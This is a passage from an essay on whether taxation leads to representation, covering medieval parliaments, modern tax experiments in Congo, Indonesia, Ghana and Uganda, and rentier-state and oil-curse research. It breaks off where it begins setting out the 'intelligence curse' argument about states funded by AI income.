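Spain had parliaments earlier than England. In 1188 Alfonso IX of León, who had just inherited his throne, summoned elected townsmen along with his bishops and nobles. The towns disliked his habit of debasing the coinage, which worked as a hidden tax. They paid him to stop for seven years at a time, so he had to keep meeting them. By the sixteenth century León was part of the kingdom of Castile, whose Cortes consisted of two deputies from each of eighteen cities.

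The economic historians Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth argue that American silver weakened the Cortes by giving the crown money that no assembly controlled. Under Philip II, silver supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of royal revenue and helped him borrow from bankers in Genoa. Van Zanden and colleagues take the same view, comparing Spain with modern oil states and with Denmark, where the king collected a toll on ships passing through the Sound and abolished parliament in 1660.

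The timing only partly fits the silver explanation. Many Castilian towns rebelled in 1520, partly over a tax that Charles V had extracted from the Cortes, and royal and noble troops defeated them the next year. Spaniards learned of the great silver deposits at Potosí only in 1545. Even with the silver, Philip II still needed the Cortes, which in 1590, after the loss of the Armada, granted him 8 million ducats over six years with conditions attached. The Cortes stopped meeting in the 1660s, when the crown was receiving much less silver. Silver probably weakened the deputies' position, but they lost it for good when royal officials began asking each city separately to renew the taxes, so that the deputies could no longer refuse together.

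France had no silver mines. In 1355, with an English attack close, the French Estates offered money on condition that they could control how it was collected and spent, meet regularly, and make nobles pay more than rich commoners. The nobles did not cooperate and the agreement failed. In 1439 Charles VII got support for a standing army, and he and his successors then kept collecting the *taille*, a direct tax, without asking the Estates General for consent again. Most nobles didn't pay it, so they had little reason to object.

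Assemblies in the Low Countries saw the danger of a tax that never needed renewing. In 1569 the Duke of Alba, who governed there for Philip II, asked for a one-off tax of 1 per cent on property and a permanent tax of 10 per cent on most sales. The provincial estates granted the property tax but offered a fixed sum for two years to postpone the sales tax. Alba tried to collect the sales tax anyway, which helped set off the revolt of 1572. From then on the Estates of Holland governed the province, meeting about 210 times a year, and taxed people more heavily than Philip ever had.

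In all these cases, a ruler had reason to keep calling an assembly as long as he periodically ran out of money. An assembly that granted a permanent tax gave up most of its leverage, even if its members were as rich as before.

### Counting the meetings

Van Zanden and colleagues tried to measure the rise and decline of 32 parliaments by counting the years in each century in which they met. They counted an assembly as a parliament only if it included townsmen. The average rose from almost nothing in the twelfth century to 36 years in the sixteenth, then fell to 30 in the seventeenth and 24 in the eighteenth. The fall was steep in southern and central Europe, while the English, Dutch and Swedish assemblies met more often.

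They also looked at English kings from 1307 to 1508 and found that Parliament always met in the first year of a reign. After a king had ruled for fifteen years, it met in only about half of the years. A new king needed support to secure his position, and he often had to renegotiate taxes that Parliament had granted only for his predecessor's lifetime.

War seems to have helped the first parliaments emerge. In *Window of Opportunity*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) identified when townsmen first joined a council with power over taxes in each of 44 European monarchies. If a monarchy had averaged one conflict a year over the previous quarter-century, its chance of acquiring a parliament of this kind in a given year was 5.6 percentage points higher than if it had not fought at all. But this held only where towns already governed themselves. Kings without a tax bureaucracy relied on these towns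 to collect the money, and a town that disliked a tax could collect it slowly. Chinese emperors fought many wars too, but they had officials to collect their taxes and no self-governing towns to persuade.

Distance also affected whether an assembly could keep meeting. *When Distance Mattered* (Stasavage, 2010) combined records of assemblies with maps of European states between 1250 and 1750, and found that compact states sustained active assemblies much more easily. At 40 kilometres a day, a deputy needed about eight days to travel from York to London, but more than two weeks from Toulouse to Paris. France's provincial assemblies lasted better than its national one. According to *When does local representation matter?*, on the political economy blog Broadstreet, they kept negotiating royal taxes in about a third of the country under the supposedly absolute monarchy.

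Abramson and Boix, in *Endogenous Parliaments* (2019), suspect that parliaments and prosperity shared an older cause. They used a much larger sample, with more than three hundred political units, including city-states, and also counted assemblies that had no townsmen. Places with many town-dwellers in 1200 had more active parliaments for centuries afterwards. Fertile soil had supported larger towns, where merchants and craftsmen became rich and numerous enough to restrain their rulers.

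Van Zanden and colleagues had found that each additional year per century in which a parliament met was associated with about 0.2 per cent more people in a region's cities. Abramson and Boix found no such effect when they compared each place with its own past and allowed for changes common to all of Europe. Growth within a place did not reliably bring more parliamentary meetings there either. Doubling a place's exposure to war was associated with about five more years of meetings per century, but this result disappeared once they accounted for how often its parliament had met before. Losing a war could lead to foreign rule, and places under foreign rule for a whole century had about 25 fewer years with a meeting than places that stayed independent.

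These studies mostly count how often parliaments met, which is a weakness they share. An assembly may meet often because it is powerful, or because its members keep refusing what the king wants and he has to call them back.

### Kings strong enough to compel

In *Kings as Judges* (2021), Boucoyannis argues that parliaments lasted where the king was already strong enough to make powerful subjects attend. Most theories assume instead that parliaments grew where a weak king needed those subjects' help.

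In medieval England, attending Parliament was at first a duty, much like serving on a jury. The nobles held their land from the king and owed him attendance at his court. The king made counties and towns send representatives and pay their expenses, which for a knight could be twice his daily wage as a soldier. The representatives also had to bring full powers to bind the people who sent them. The idea came from Roman law, in which a client had to accept what his agent agreed to in court. Edward I required such powers in 1295 so that no business would "remain unfinished" for lack of them. A town could not later refuse a tax by claiming that its representative had no authority to accept it.

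Parliament was also a court. People wanted judgments and remedies all the time, while kings asked for taxes only now and then. Boucoyannis reports in *Medieval Institutions* that in England and France at most a third of such meetings dealt with taxes before 1350, and only 15 per cent did in the two decades before 1295. English kings made their nobles help to hear petitions, so the most powerful people in the country were already meeting regularly when a king needed money. They could discuss his demand together and resist it.

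The French king could not make his great lords do this work, so he staffed his high court, the Parlement of Paris, with paid officials. When he wanted taxes, he had to create a separate assembly, the Estates General. The court met regularly until the Revolution, but the Estates General did not. In Castile, too, the king had little judicial power over nobles and clergy, and the Cortes came to represent only towns.

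Boucoyannis compares thirteen European cases, with Russia and the Ottoman Empire as contrasts, and her evidence is most detailed for England. Before Parliament emerged, English kings took two to three times as much tax per head as French kings. The crown confiscated the land of at least 44 per cent of 317 nobles who lived between 1200 and 1350, for breaking their feudal obligations. Before 1400, England could raise three times as many soldiers per head as France.

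On this view, people who bargained well on their own often failed to get a parliament. Some French assemblies obtained refunds when the war they had paid for never happened, and many French deputies insisted on consulting their towns before agreeing to anything. *Power over the most Powerful*, published by the University of Oxford, adds an Ottoman example. When Sultan Selim II was about to dispossess the monks of Mount Athos in 1568, they threatened to sell everything and scatter, which would have cost him their taxes, and he gave way at once. A generation earlier, Henry VIII had closed England's monasteries and taken their land with Parliament's approval. The monks of Athos had the kind of leverage that Bates and Lien describe, and it saved their property without giving anyone a seat in an assembly.

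### Did weak kings or strong kings call parliaments?

The two accounts agree on many facts, including that countries with strong parliaments paid heavy taxes. In the bargaining account, people paid more because they had consented. Boucoyannis thinks England's kings could already collect more before Parliament existed, and the figures for tax per head from that time support this.

The small share of meetings about taxes is weaker evidence. A king might need consent at only one meeting in seven and still need it badly. Henry III's reign is awkward for Boucoyannis's argument. After 1237 his barons refused ten requests for a tax, and he received no general tax from the laity for about thirty years. Boucoyannis replies that Henry had already taken large sums by other means, which was one of the barons' complaints. But if the barons could refuse him ten times, Henry was not simply compelling people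 to pay. By 1258 he was so short of money for a scheme to make his younger son king of Sicily that he had to accept a council of barons to supervise his government.

Other research links parliaments to periods when kings were weak. Andrej Kokkonen, Jørgen Møller and Anders Sundell found that parliaments met more often when the ruler was a child, which fits the frequent meetings at the start of English reigns. Boucoyannis answers that kings were weak at times all over Europe, but that these periods left a lasting parliament only where strong kings had ruled before and afterwards.

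Both sides could be right, because they are mostly explaining different things. A king's strength seems to better explain which countries acquired a parliament for the whole realm, while his need for money better explains when he called it and what he had to concede. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may have been important once parliaments existed. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Cox and colleagues date a parliament from the arrival of townsmen, while Boucoyannis thinks the regular presence of nobles made the institution last.

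The algebra of bargaining also shows how a king's power to assemble his subjects can make them harder to coerce. A strong king can easily coerce one baron, so s, the share he can seize, is high, and C, the cost of seizing it, is low. If he forces all his barons to meet, they may discover that they can refuse together, which lowers s and raises C.

In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) offer a formal model with a similar result. A state and its society each invest in their own strength, partly to keep up with the other. If one is far ahead, the other gives up and both stop investing much. If they are evenly matched, both grow stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Britain and Switzerland but not in Prussia or Montenegro. The model can explain why similar countries diverged, though it relies on small early differences that are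 easier to identify once the outcome is known.

### Who sat in these parliaments?

Nobles dominated the early English Parliament. Representatives of counties and towns attended only 6 of 50 parliaments between 1258 and 1286, and became a permanent part of Parliament only after 1327. These representatives were mostly knights and prosperous townsmen. From 1430, a man needed land worth at least 40 shillings a year to vote in a county election. Even after the Glorious Revolution, perhaps 4 or 5 per cent of the population could vote.

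Other assemblies were no broader. In the Estates of Holland after the revolt, the nobles had one vote and eighteen towns had one each, and small groups of wealthy families ran the towns. Elsewhere the clergy usually also had seats. Sweden was unusual in giving peasants their own estate, though landless labourers had no place in the assembly. The peasants' inclusion fits the bargaining account quite well, since Swedish farmers owned much of the land and the crown relied on them for both taxes and soldiers.

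People without a vote paid plenty of tax. By 1790 more than three-quarters of Britain's tax revenue came from customs and duties on goods such as beer, salt and candles. The government collected the beer duty from brewers, who passed it on in the price. A labourer could avoid it only by drinking less beer, and he could not set conditions on paying it. The state needed money from millions of people like him but gave them no representation in return.

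The need for taxes can therefore explain at most why kings shared power with a small minority, and even there Boucoyannis gives good reasons to doubt that the need came first. Most other people got the vote only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, after governments had been taxing them for generations. This history suggests that if a state stopped needing taxes from its population, large taxpayers would lose bargaining power, but it gives much less reason to think that taxes had protected everyone else.

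## Does taxation lead to representation today?

The history of parliaments covers a few dozen kingdoms with patchy records. For the period since 1970, political scientists have government accounts and yearly ratings of democracy for most of the world, so they can look for the relationship between taxation and representation in many more places. Unlike historians, they can also run experiments in which a government taxes some people and not others, at random, and compare how the two groups behave.

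The best-known comparison of countries is Michael Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), which used figures for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross pointed out that the claim that taxation leads to representation could mean two things. People might demand a say in government when taxes take a large share of their income, or when they are getting a poor deal because taxes are high compared with what the government spends.

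Suppose one government collects taxes worth 20 per cent of national income and spends 25 per cent, while another collects 40 per cent and spends 50. If the tax burden itself angers people, the second government should face much more pressure. If people care about the price of public services, both should face the same pressure, because taxes cover 80 per cent of spending in each country. In that case, a third government that collects 20 per cent and spends 40, thanks to oil or foreign aid, should face the least.

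Ross found no support for the idea that high taxes relative to income lead to democracy, but high taxes relative to government spending did predict it. The effect was modest for a theory that is supposed to explain where parliaments came from. On a scale of democracy from 0 to 10, the coefficient was 1.02 after five years and 2.22 after ten. Taken literally, the larger figure means that a government whose taxes covered all its spending would score 2.22 points higher ten years later than a similar one that collected no taxes, but few countries differ by that much. An increase of one standard deviation went with at most 0.48 points, which implies that a standard deviation was about 22 percentage points of spending. So if taxes came to cover 80 per cent of a government's spending instead of 58 per cent, Ross's estimate implies a democracy score about half a point higher a decade later.

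The pattern Ross found may also not be an effect of taxation. In the 1980s many indebted governments in Latin America and Africa cut spending and raised taxes, often because foreign lenders insisted, so taxes rose relative to spending. The same debt crises discredited a number of military rulers, and after the Cold War many donors began to press for elections. A country could therefore show this pattern even if its taxpayers never bargained with the government. Measuring democracy five or ten years later helps establish which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause.

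Representation can also reduce taxation. Odd-Helge Fjeldstad and Ole Therkildsen describe how Tanzania and Uganda abolished their unpopular local head taxes, in 2003 and 2005 respectively, after elections had become more competitive and politicians saw that ending these taxes would win votes.

Later comparisons have produced mixed results. Jeffrey Timmons's *The Fiscal Contract* (2005) used data from about ninety countries and found that governments which taxed the poor more heavily provided more basic public services, while those which taxed the rich more heavily were better at protecting property. That looks like an exchange, though it concerns services rather than a share in power. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal later assembled better revenue figures and found that governments with more non-tax revenue tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute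 the link between oil and dictatorship, which is the main part of that pattern.

### When do taxpayers get something back?

In *Taxation, Responsiveness and Accountability in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015), Prichard followed the politics of tax in Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia over several decades to look for bargaining between governments and taxpayers, which a regression can't show.

Ghana provides the clearest example. In 1995 its government introduced a value-added tax of 17.5 per cent. Huge crowds marched against it in Accra, several people died, and the government withdrew the tax within months. In 1998 it reintroduced the tax at 10 per cent, after a long effort to explain it to the public. When it wanted a higher rate in 2000, it promised the extra money to an education fund. A few years later, a new government added a levy for health insurance. Ghanaians ended up paying more, but they had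 some influence over what the money was for.

Prichard found that open exchanges like this were fairly uncommon. More often, people resisted taxes quietly, and the government either ran short of money and became easier to defeat, or made reforms years later. Taxes also led businesses to form associations, which then lobbied on other issues. These indirect effects may take anywhere from two to twenty years to appear, so a regression with a fixed lag of five or ten years could easily miss them.

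In his account, taxpayers are more likely to gain something when the government badly needs revenue, when they can avoid or resist the tax, and when they can organize. It also helps if the tax is politically visible and there is a forum for negotiation, such as a parliament or a business council. Most of these conditions resemble the four steps of the bargain. Ethiopia's ruling party left little room for independent organizations, so taxpayers there had less chance to bargain openly, however much the government wanted their money.

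This method required Prichard to judge why governments acted as they did, which is difficult because politicians seldom admit that they gave way over a tax. It is also difficult to tell from three countries which of the conditions matter most.

### A door-to-door tax in Congo

The best evidence on how people react to a new tax comes from Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and the province governed from Kananga lost its diamond region. The province's finance minister said revenue fell by 40 per cent. The governor turned to a property tax that was already law but that almost nobody paid. Losing the diamond region had raised k in the algebra of bargaining, because the province had lost its main substitute for its citizens' money.

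Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied what happened next. The government randomly chose 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods for its first campaign, in 2016, and planned to reach the rest a year later. Collectors went from house to house, wrote a taxpayer number on the wall or door, and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about 2 dollars, roughly a day's income for the median household. Violence later kept Weigel's surveyors out of part of the city, so the results cover 356 neighbourhoods.

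The share of owners who paid the tax rose from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. To test whether the campaign also changed their politics, Weigel measured two kinds of political participation that took money and time. His team invited about 1,900 owners to town hall meetings chaired by the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry. They also gave about 2,900 owners a government evaluation form to drop in a locked box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods without the campaign, 16 per cent of owners attended a meeting or delivered a form. The share was 5 percentage points higher in taxed neighbourhoods. Taking part cost owners about a day's household income on average, in fares and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading, although participation was measured an average of eight months after the collectors' visit.

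Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best. At the meetings, a third of the comments tied taxes to better government. One person complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" In taxed neighbourhoods, 86 per cent of the people who took part had not paid, so they could still withhold the tax.

But people who had paid took part about as often as those who had been registered by the collectors but hadn't paid. This is a problem for the bargaining explanation, because those who had paid had already given up that year's leverage, though they may have been thinking of the next year's tax. It also counts against the idea that people feel entitled to a say because they have handed over money.

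The campaign may have worked partly by signalling that the government was capable. Fewer than half of the residents had heard of the provincial tax ministry beforehand. Afterwards, people in taxed neighbourhoods thought the government knew more about them, raised more money and wasted less of it. Residents have more reason to lobby such a government, even if they don't intend to withhold tax. But people living just across the street from a taxed neighbourhood, who could watch the collectors at work, did not become more active, which is evidence against this explanation.

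These results come from people's first encounter with formal taxation. ICTD, a research centre on tax and development, notes that they can't show whether people would react the same way to a further increase, or would stop reacting once they were used to being asked to pay. It also notes that 75 per cent of those who attended the meetings were men. Weigel's team had supplied the invitations and the forms, and the same resentment might not lead to any action in a city where nobody organizes a meeting with the finance minister.

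For every hundred property owners, the campaign raised less than 40 dollars and led about five more people to make demands. Weigel concludes that a government that wants money without demands would do better to tax imports or consumer goods, because people would pay the tax through higher prices. This may be one reason many undemocratic governments make so little use of property and income taxes.

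De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, where they expect value-added tax to provoke much less public pressure than direct taxes. Weigel cites evidence for this from cross-country comparisons and experiments. Britain's beer duty, which labourers paid without any say in it, fits the argument well, but the Accra protests do not, because they were against a value-added tax. However, a new tax that raises prices on a particular day is easy to notice, and most people may stop noticing it after a few years.

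### Paying a tax in an experiment

Kananga's campaign registered people, asked them for money and showed them that the government could find them, all in the same visit. Researchers have used smaller experiments to try to isolate the effect of paying.

*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) studied 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, a poor, oil-producing district on the Indonesian island of Java, in the run-up to the district's 2010 election. Canvassers visited people at home and paid them for their time. One group received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and then had to hand back 4,000 as a pretend tax to the district. The other group received 10,000 and kept it all, so everyone ended up with the same amount. The canvassers told the taxed group that taxpayers supplied much of the district's money, and told the untaxed group that most of it came from central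 government grants and natural resources.

Everyone also received a postcard on which they could tell the head of the district whether they were satisfied.

| | No tax | Pretend tax |
|---|---|---|
| Want to learn how the district spends its budget | 76% | 81% |
| Want to learn what the district government is doing | 76% | 79% |
| Think they should pay more attention to it | 91% | 90% |
| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
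| Sent a complaint, minus those who sent praise | 74% | 76% |

Only the difference in the top row is clearly too large to be due to chance. People who paid the pretend tax were more curious about the budget, but no more willing overall to do anything about it.

Paler also gave half of each group figures on how the district had spent its money. Only about 30 per cent had gone on programmes and services for citizens, much less than most people had thought. The pretend tax raised net complaints by 6 percentage points among those who didn't see these figures, but made no clear difference among those who did.

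Seeing the budget figures had at least as much effect as paying the tax. The figures raised interest in the budget by 7 points among the untaxed and 8 among the taxed, and they raised net complaints by 7 points among the untaxed. So bad news about the budget can lead people to take an interest and complain even when they aren't paying for it. This gives some reason to hope that citizens won't be passive when their government has plenty of oil money, though it depends on somebody being free to publish the accounts.

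Other researchers re-ran the original code and data from *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler's 2013 article on the experiment, and reproduced seven of the eight claims they examined, according to FORRT's page on the article. That supports the calculations, but nobody repeated the experiment with new people.

Lucy Martin proposed that paying tax might matter because of loss aversion, which means that people usually mind losing something they have more than missing out on a gain of the same size. Suppose a citizen feels losses twice as strongly as missed gains. If an official steals 4 coins that she paid in tax, it hurts her as much as missing out on 8. If he steals 4 coins of oil money, she misses out on only 4. If punishing him is as bad for her as missing out on 6 coins, she will punish him for stealing the tax but not for stealing the oil money.

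Martin tested this in laboratory games in Uganda. A player in the role of citizen could give up money to punish a leader who kept too much of a common fund. Citizens were 12 per cent more willing to punish when the fund came from a tax on their own earnings. The increase was 30 per cent in the group with the most experience of paying real taxes, which suggests that the effect need not wear off as people get used to paying. In Kananga, however, those who paid were no more active than those who didn't, which is hard to explain by loss aversion. Punishing a leader in a game is also much safer than challenging a real official.

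### Oil, aid and the feeling of ownership

*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people watch tax money more closely than other government revenue, as they should if paying makes them watch their government. It used identical experiments on large, representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. People heard about government money from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and could then sign a petition or donate money to have the spending scrutinized. About half did so, and people were no more likely to act over taxes than over oil or aid. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests that this is because value-added tax hides how much people pay, and because people in both countries feel strongly that all public money belongs to them.

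This failure to find the expected effect is serious, because the samples were large and the result was the same in both countries. But it doesn't directly contradict the results from Kananga or from Martin's games, where somebody asked people for money or took it from them. People in Ghana and Uganda only heard where the money had come from. The simplest way to reconcile the studies is that a request for money can prompt people to act, while merely knowing that taxes fund the government does not.

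Some of the same researchers then studied people's sense of ownership over public money in *Owning It* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), which combined laboratory-style experiments in both countries with a national survey experiment in Uganda. People with a stronger sense of ownership put more pressure on leaders. Simple interventions could strengthen that feeling about oil and aid money until people demanded as much accountability for it as they did for taxes.

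Results from Peru were different. Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in districts that receive fees from mining companies. They varied whether a budget of fixed size came from local taxes or mining fees, and tried to make people feel that the money was theirs. This was easier with taxes than with mining fees, but many people hardly knew what they paid in tax, which limited how much they saw even tax money as their own.

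If Ghanaians think of oil revenue as theirs, people elsewhere may feel the same about a state's income from AI, and keep demanding a say long after they stop paying much tax. That would be a reason to doubt that such a state's citizens would become passive. But it would not answer Kulveit and colleagues' main worry, which is about the government's incentives to listen.

### How do governments respond?

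Nearly all the experiments test whether people who are taxed make demands, not whether the government gives in. Weigel did not study how Kananga's government responded. Any reward for the neighbourhoods that complained would have been hard to detect, because city-wide budgets take years to change and most public services cover more than one neighbourhood. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda included more than 500 members of parliament, but recorded their beliefs about different kinds of revenue, which may not reliably predict how they vote on a budget.

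The best evidence on what officials do comes from local government in Latin America. Lucie Gadenne found that Brazilian municipalities that raised more in taxes, with help from a programme to modernize their tax offices, provided more and better school buildings, while those that received larger grants did not. Weigel cites other research from the region linking greater reliance on taxes to less corruption. Municipalities chose whether to join the programme, so those that did may have had unusually capable mayors. Brazilians could also already vote their mayors out, so these studies are about responsiveness in places that already had representation.

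Researchers in Sierra Leone tested the exchange in reverse, giving people a say first and then seeing whether they paid. Residents used their phones to discuss local spending in digital town halls. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* describes the results, which Kevin Grieco and colleagues published as a working paper in 2025. The town halls made residents see the government as more legitimate. But only supporters of the party in power became more likely to pay their taxes, while Levi's virtuous circle would require opponents to pay too.

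The least tested link in the theory is the last one, that governments facing demands from taxpayers give them lasting power over decisions. Only the studies that compare countries measure whether regimes changed, and they can't show that taxes caused the change. To test this link by experiment, researchers would have to assign taxes to whole countries at random and then wait for decades.

No experiment has tested the effect of removing a tax either. In all of them, researchers ask people for a tax, or remind them of one, and see whether they become more demanding. If governments came to rely on income from AI instead, they would stop taxing people who have paid taxes and voted all their lives. The nearest equivalent is in oil-producing countries, some of which stopped taxing their people once the oil money arrived.

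## Do states that live on oil ignore their citizens?

In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, governments got more than 90 per cent of their revenue from oil and collected almost no tax. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace research on such "rentier states" to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. He meant states whose governments receive large rents directly from foreign people, companies or governments. His essay was mostly about industrial development, but he ended by observing that a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens is independent of them and can afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

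The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi developed this remark into a theory. His *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) set four conditions for a rentier state. Rents must dominate the economy and come largely from abroad, few people must be involved in producing them, and the government must receive most of the money. The Arab oil states met all four. Only 2 or 3 per cent of their workers produced and distributed the oil wealth, which accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of national income.

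Beblawi insisted that the rent had to come from abroad. A country that lives on domestic rents still needs a productive population to pay them, just as a landlord needs tenants to farm the land. Foreign buyers of oil can support a country that produces little else. Beblawi also excluded countries that earn a lot from tourism if most of their people work for that income.

### Taxes, favours and police

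Later writers reduced the theory to the slogan "no representation without taxation", but oil money could weaken citizens in three different ways.

Oil money could remove a government's reason to bargain with its citizens. Beblawi thought that people who pay almost no tax make far fewer demands to take part in politics. The experiments in Ghana and Uganda cast doubt on this, since people there wanted as much scrutiny of oil money as of taxes. But a government with oil can ignore such demands more easily, because it can use oil money in place of taxes.

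Rulers could also buy loyalty. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from leading families, at prices that had little to do with market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Ordinary citizens received free or very cheap health care and schooling, and most who wanted a government job could get one. Kuwait also reserved shares in new companies for its citizens, and those who didn't want the shares sold the right to buy them. Beblawi thought citizenship had become a financial asset and people received public services partly as favours from a generous ruler.

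Oil could also pay for repression. Gulf rulers had once relied on groups at home for military protection, but MERIP's *Oil, Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries* (1997) describes how they came to rely instead on treaties and military cooperation with Britain and the United States. Gulf rulers could also help one another, as in March 2011, when Saudi troops and Emirati police entered Bahrain while its government was crushing mass protests.

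A ruler who buys loyalty has to keep people reasonably comfortable, while one who relies on force can leave them poor. Neither method always works. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in the 1970s, a large army and a feared secret police, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote, pointed out that he "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class".

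### The merchants of Kuwait and Qatar

Before oil, the economies of Kuwait and Qatar relied largely on pearls, and their rulers depended on merchants for money. In 1910 several of Kuwait's richest merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and crews to escape new taxes, and the ruler gave up the taxes to get them back. Bates and Lien attributed this kind of leverage to owners of movable wealth.

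In 1938, when business was bad and the ruling family was divided, the merchants went further and obtained an elected council. According to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*, Britain, which controlled Kuwait's foreign relations, at first hoped to guide the movement. But when the council took an interest in oil, British officials feared for British concessions and went back to supporting the ruler, Sheikh Ahmad. He dissolved the council for good in March 1939.

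In *State formation and oil*, the political scientist Jill Crystal (1990) describes a tacit arrangement that rulers and trading families reached in Kuwait and Qatar once the oil money arrived. The rulers no longer needed to tax the merchants, and the merchants withdrew from formal politics in return for a guarantee of their economic survival. Crystal calls this "a trade of power for wealth". In Kuwait, she writes, the ruler replaced his merchant allies with his own relatives, whom earlier rulers had largely kept out of government, and with supporters among the wider population. Qatar's merchants had been weaker to begin with, and Crystal found that its ruler came to dominate them much more thoroughly.

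The merchants' retreat fits rentier state theory well, but the defeat of their council fits less well. Kuwait exported no oil until 1946, seven years after Ahmad dissolved the council. British concern about future oil helped to defeat the merchants while the ruler still needed other revenue.

A simple version of the theory also doesn't explain why the merchants got anything, since a ruler who no longer needed their taxes had no fiscal reason to make them rich. He may have remembered that they could cause trouble. Crystal argues that the campaigns of the 1930s gave the merchants a sense of community, which later helped them pass privileged access to oil wealth on to their children and grandchildren.

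Not all of the merchants left politics. Nosova, in a thesis on Kuwait's merchant elite, found that some families had been continuously active in parliament and had not always supported the government. They still had considerable influence over how the government distributed money.

The theory does not easily explain why Kuwait had a parliament. Kuwait elected a National Assembly in 1963, when oil revenue was already plentiful. Iraq had claimed the entire country in 1961, which gave the emir a good reason to want his people's support. Later emirs closed the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis gained representation despite the country's oil wealth, but that wealth allowed their rulers to govern without an assembly for years at a time.

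### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: low taxes combined with patronage, repression, and the failure of oil-based growth to bring the social changes, such as more education and more specialized work, that usually encourage democracy.

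Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Bad government might also cause dependence on oil, by driving other industries away. They therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared countries with their own past. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found that greater reliance went with less democracy in only 8, more democracy in 19, and no clear pattern in the other 26. In a broader model covering 163 countries, higher oil income went with more democracy.

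Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that comparing a country only with its own past is not enough. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more over the same years.

They also thought that most of the two centuries of data were irrelevant. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least 100 dollars' worth of oil per person, in 2007 prices. Until the 1970s a few Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, it should have done so mainly after this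 change.

The data fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. If only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil per person count as producers, the others' rate was five times as high.

Their statistical model gives smaller and less stable results. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil income, or 2,618 dollars per person, reduced a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they assumed the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because other studies suggest that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. They admit they can't prove that nationalization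 caused the change. The Gulf monarchies also had powerful foreign protectors during these decades, while many other dictatorships lost theirs when the Cold War ended.

Smith and Waldner accept that oil matters but doubt that it has one general effect. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, while the Middle East's have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia divided between democracies and lasting dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia, which had plenty of oil and long-established authoritarian governments, both democratized around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner argue that any oil curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

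Smith and Waldner think even those cases mislead, because of survivorship bias. If five of ten small sheikhdoms have oil, those five might attract foreign protection and become independent countries, while larger neighbours absorb the others. A researcher who later compares the world's countries would find five oil-rich monarchies and no similar monarchies without oil. Oil would seem to have produced autocracy, although sheikhs ruled all ten places beforehand. Something like this happened in southern Arabia, where the new state of South Yemen absorbed a number of sultanates with little or no oil in 1967. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner no longer found an oil curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

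This correction changes what we can conclude from the Gulf cases, but it doesn't show that oil is harmless to the people living there. If oil is the reason a dynasty still has a country to rule, it has helped to keep that dynasty in power. We don't know whether its subjects would otherwise have lived under a democracy or under a different dictatorship, as the people of South Yemen did.

Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Colonial origins of the resource curse*, a study of Brunei, suggests that researchers disagree partly because they have paid too little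 attention to how oil would produce such effects. There is reasonably good evidence that oil helped some autocrats stay in power after about 1980, especially in the Gulf, but much weaker evidence that oil generally makes countries less democratic.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built their argument about AI on this research. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they compare advanced AI to oil and warn that whoever lives on income from it will stop investing in people. Their argument has five main premises:

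1. States and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, or because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting.
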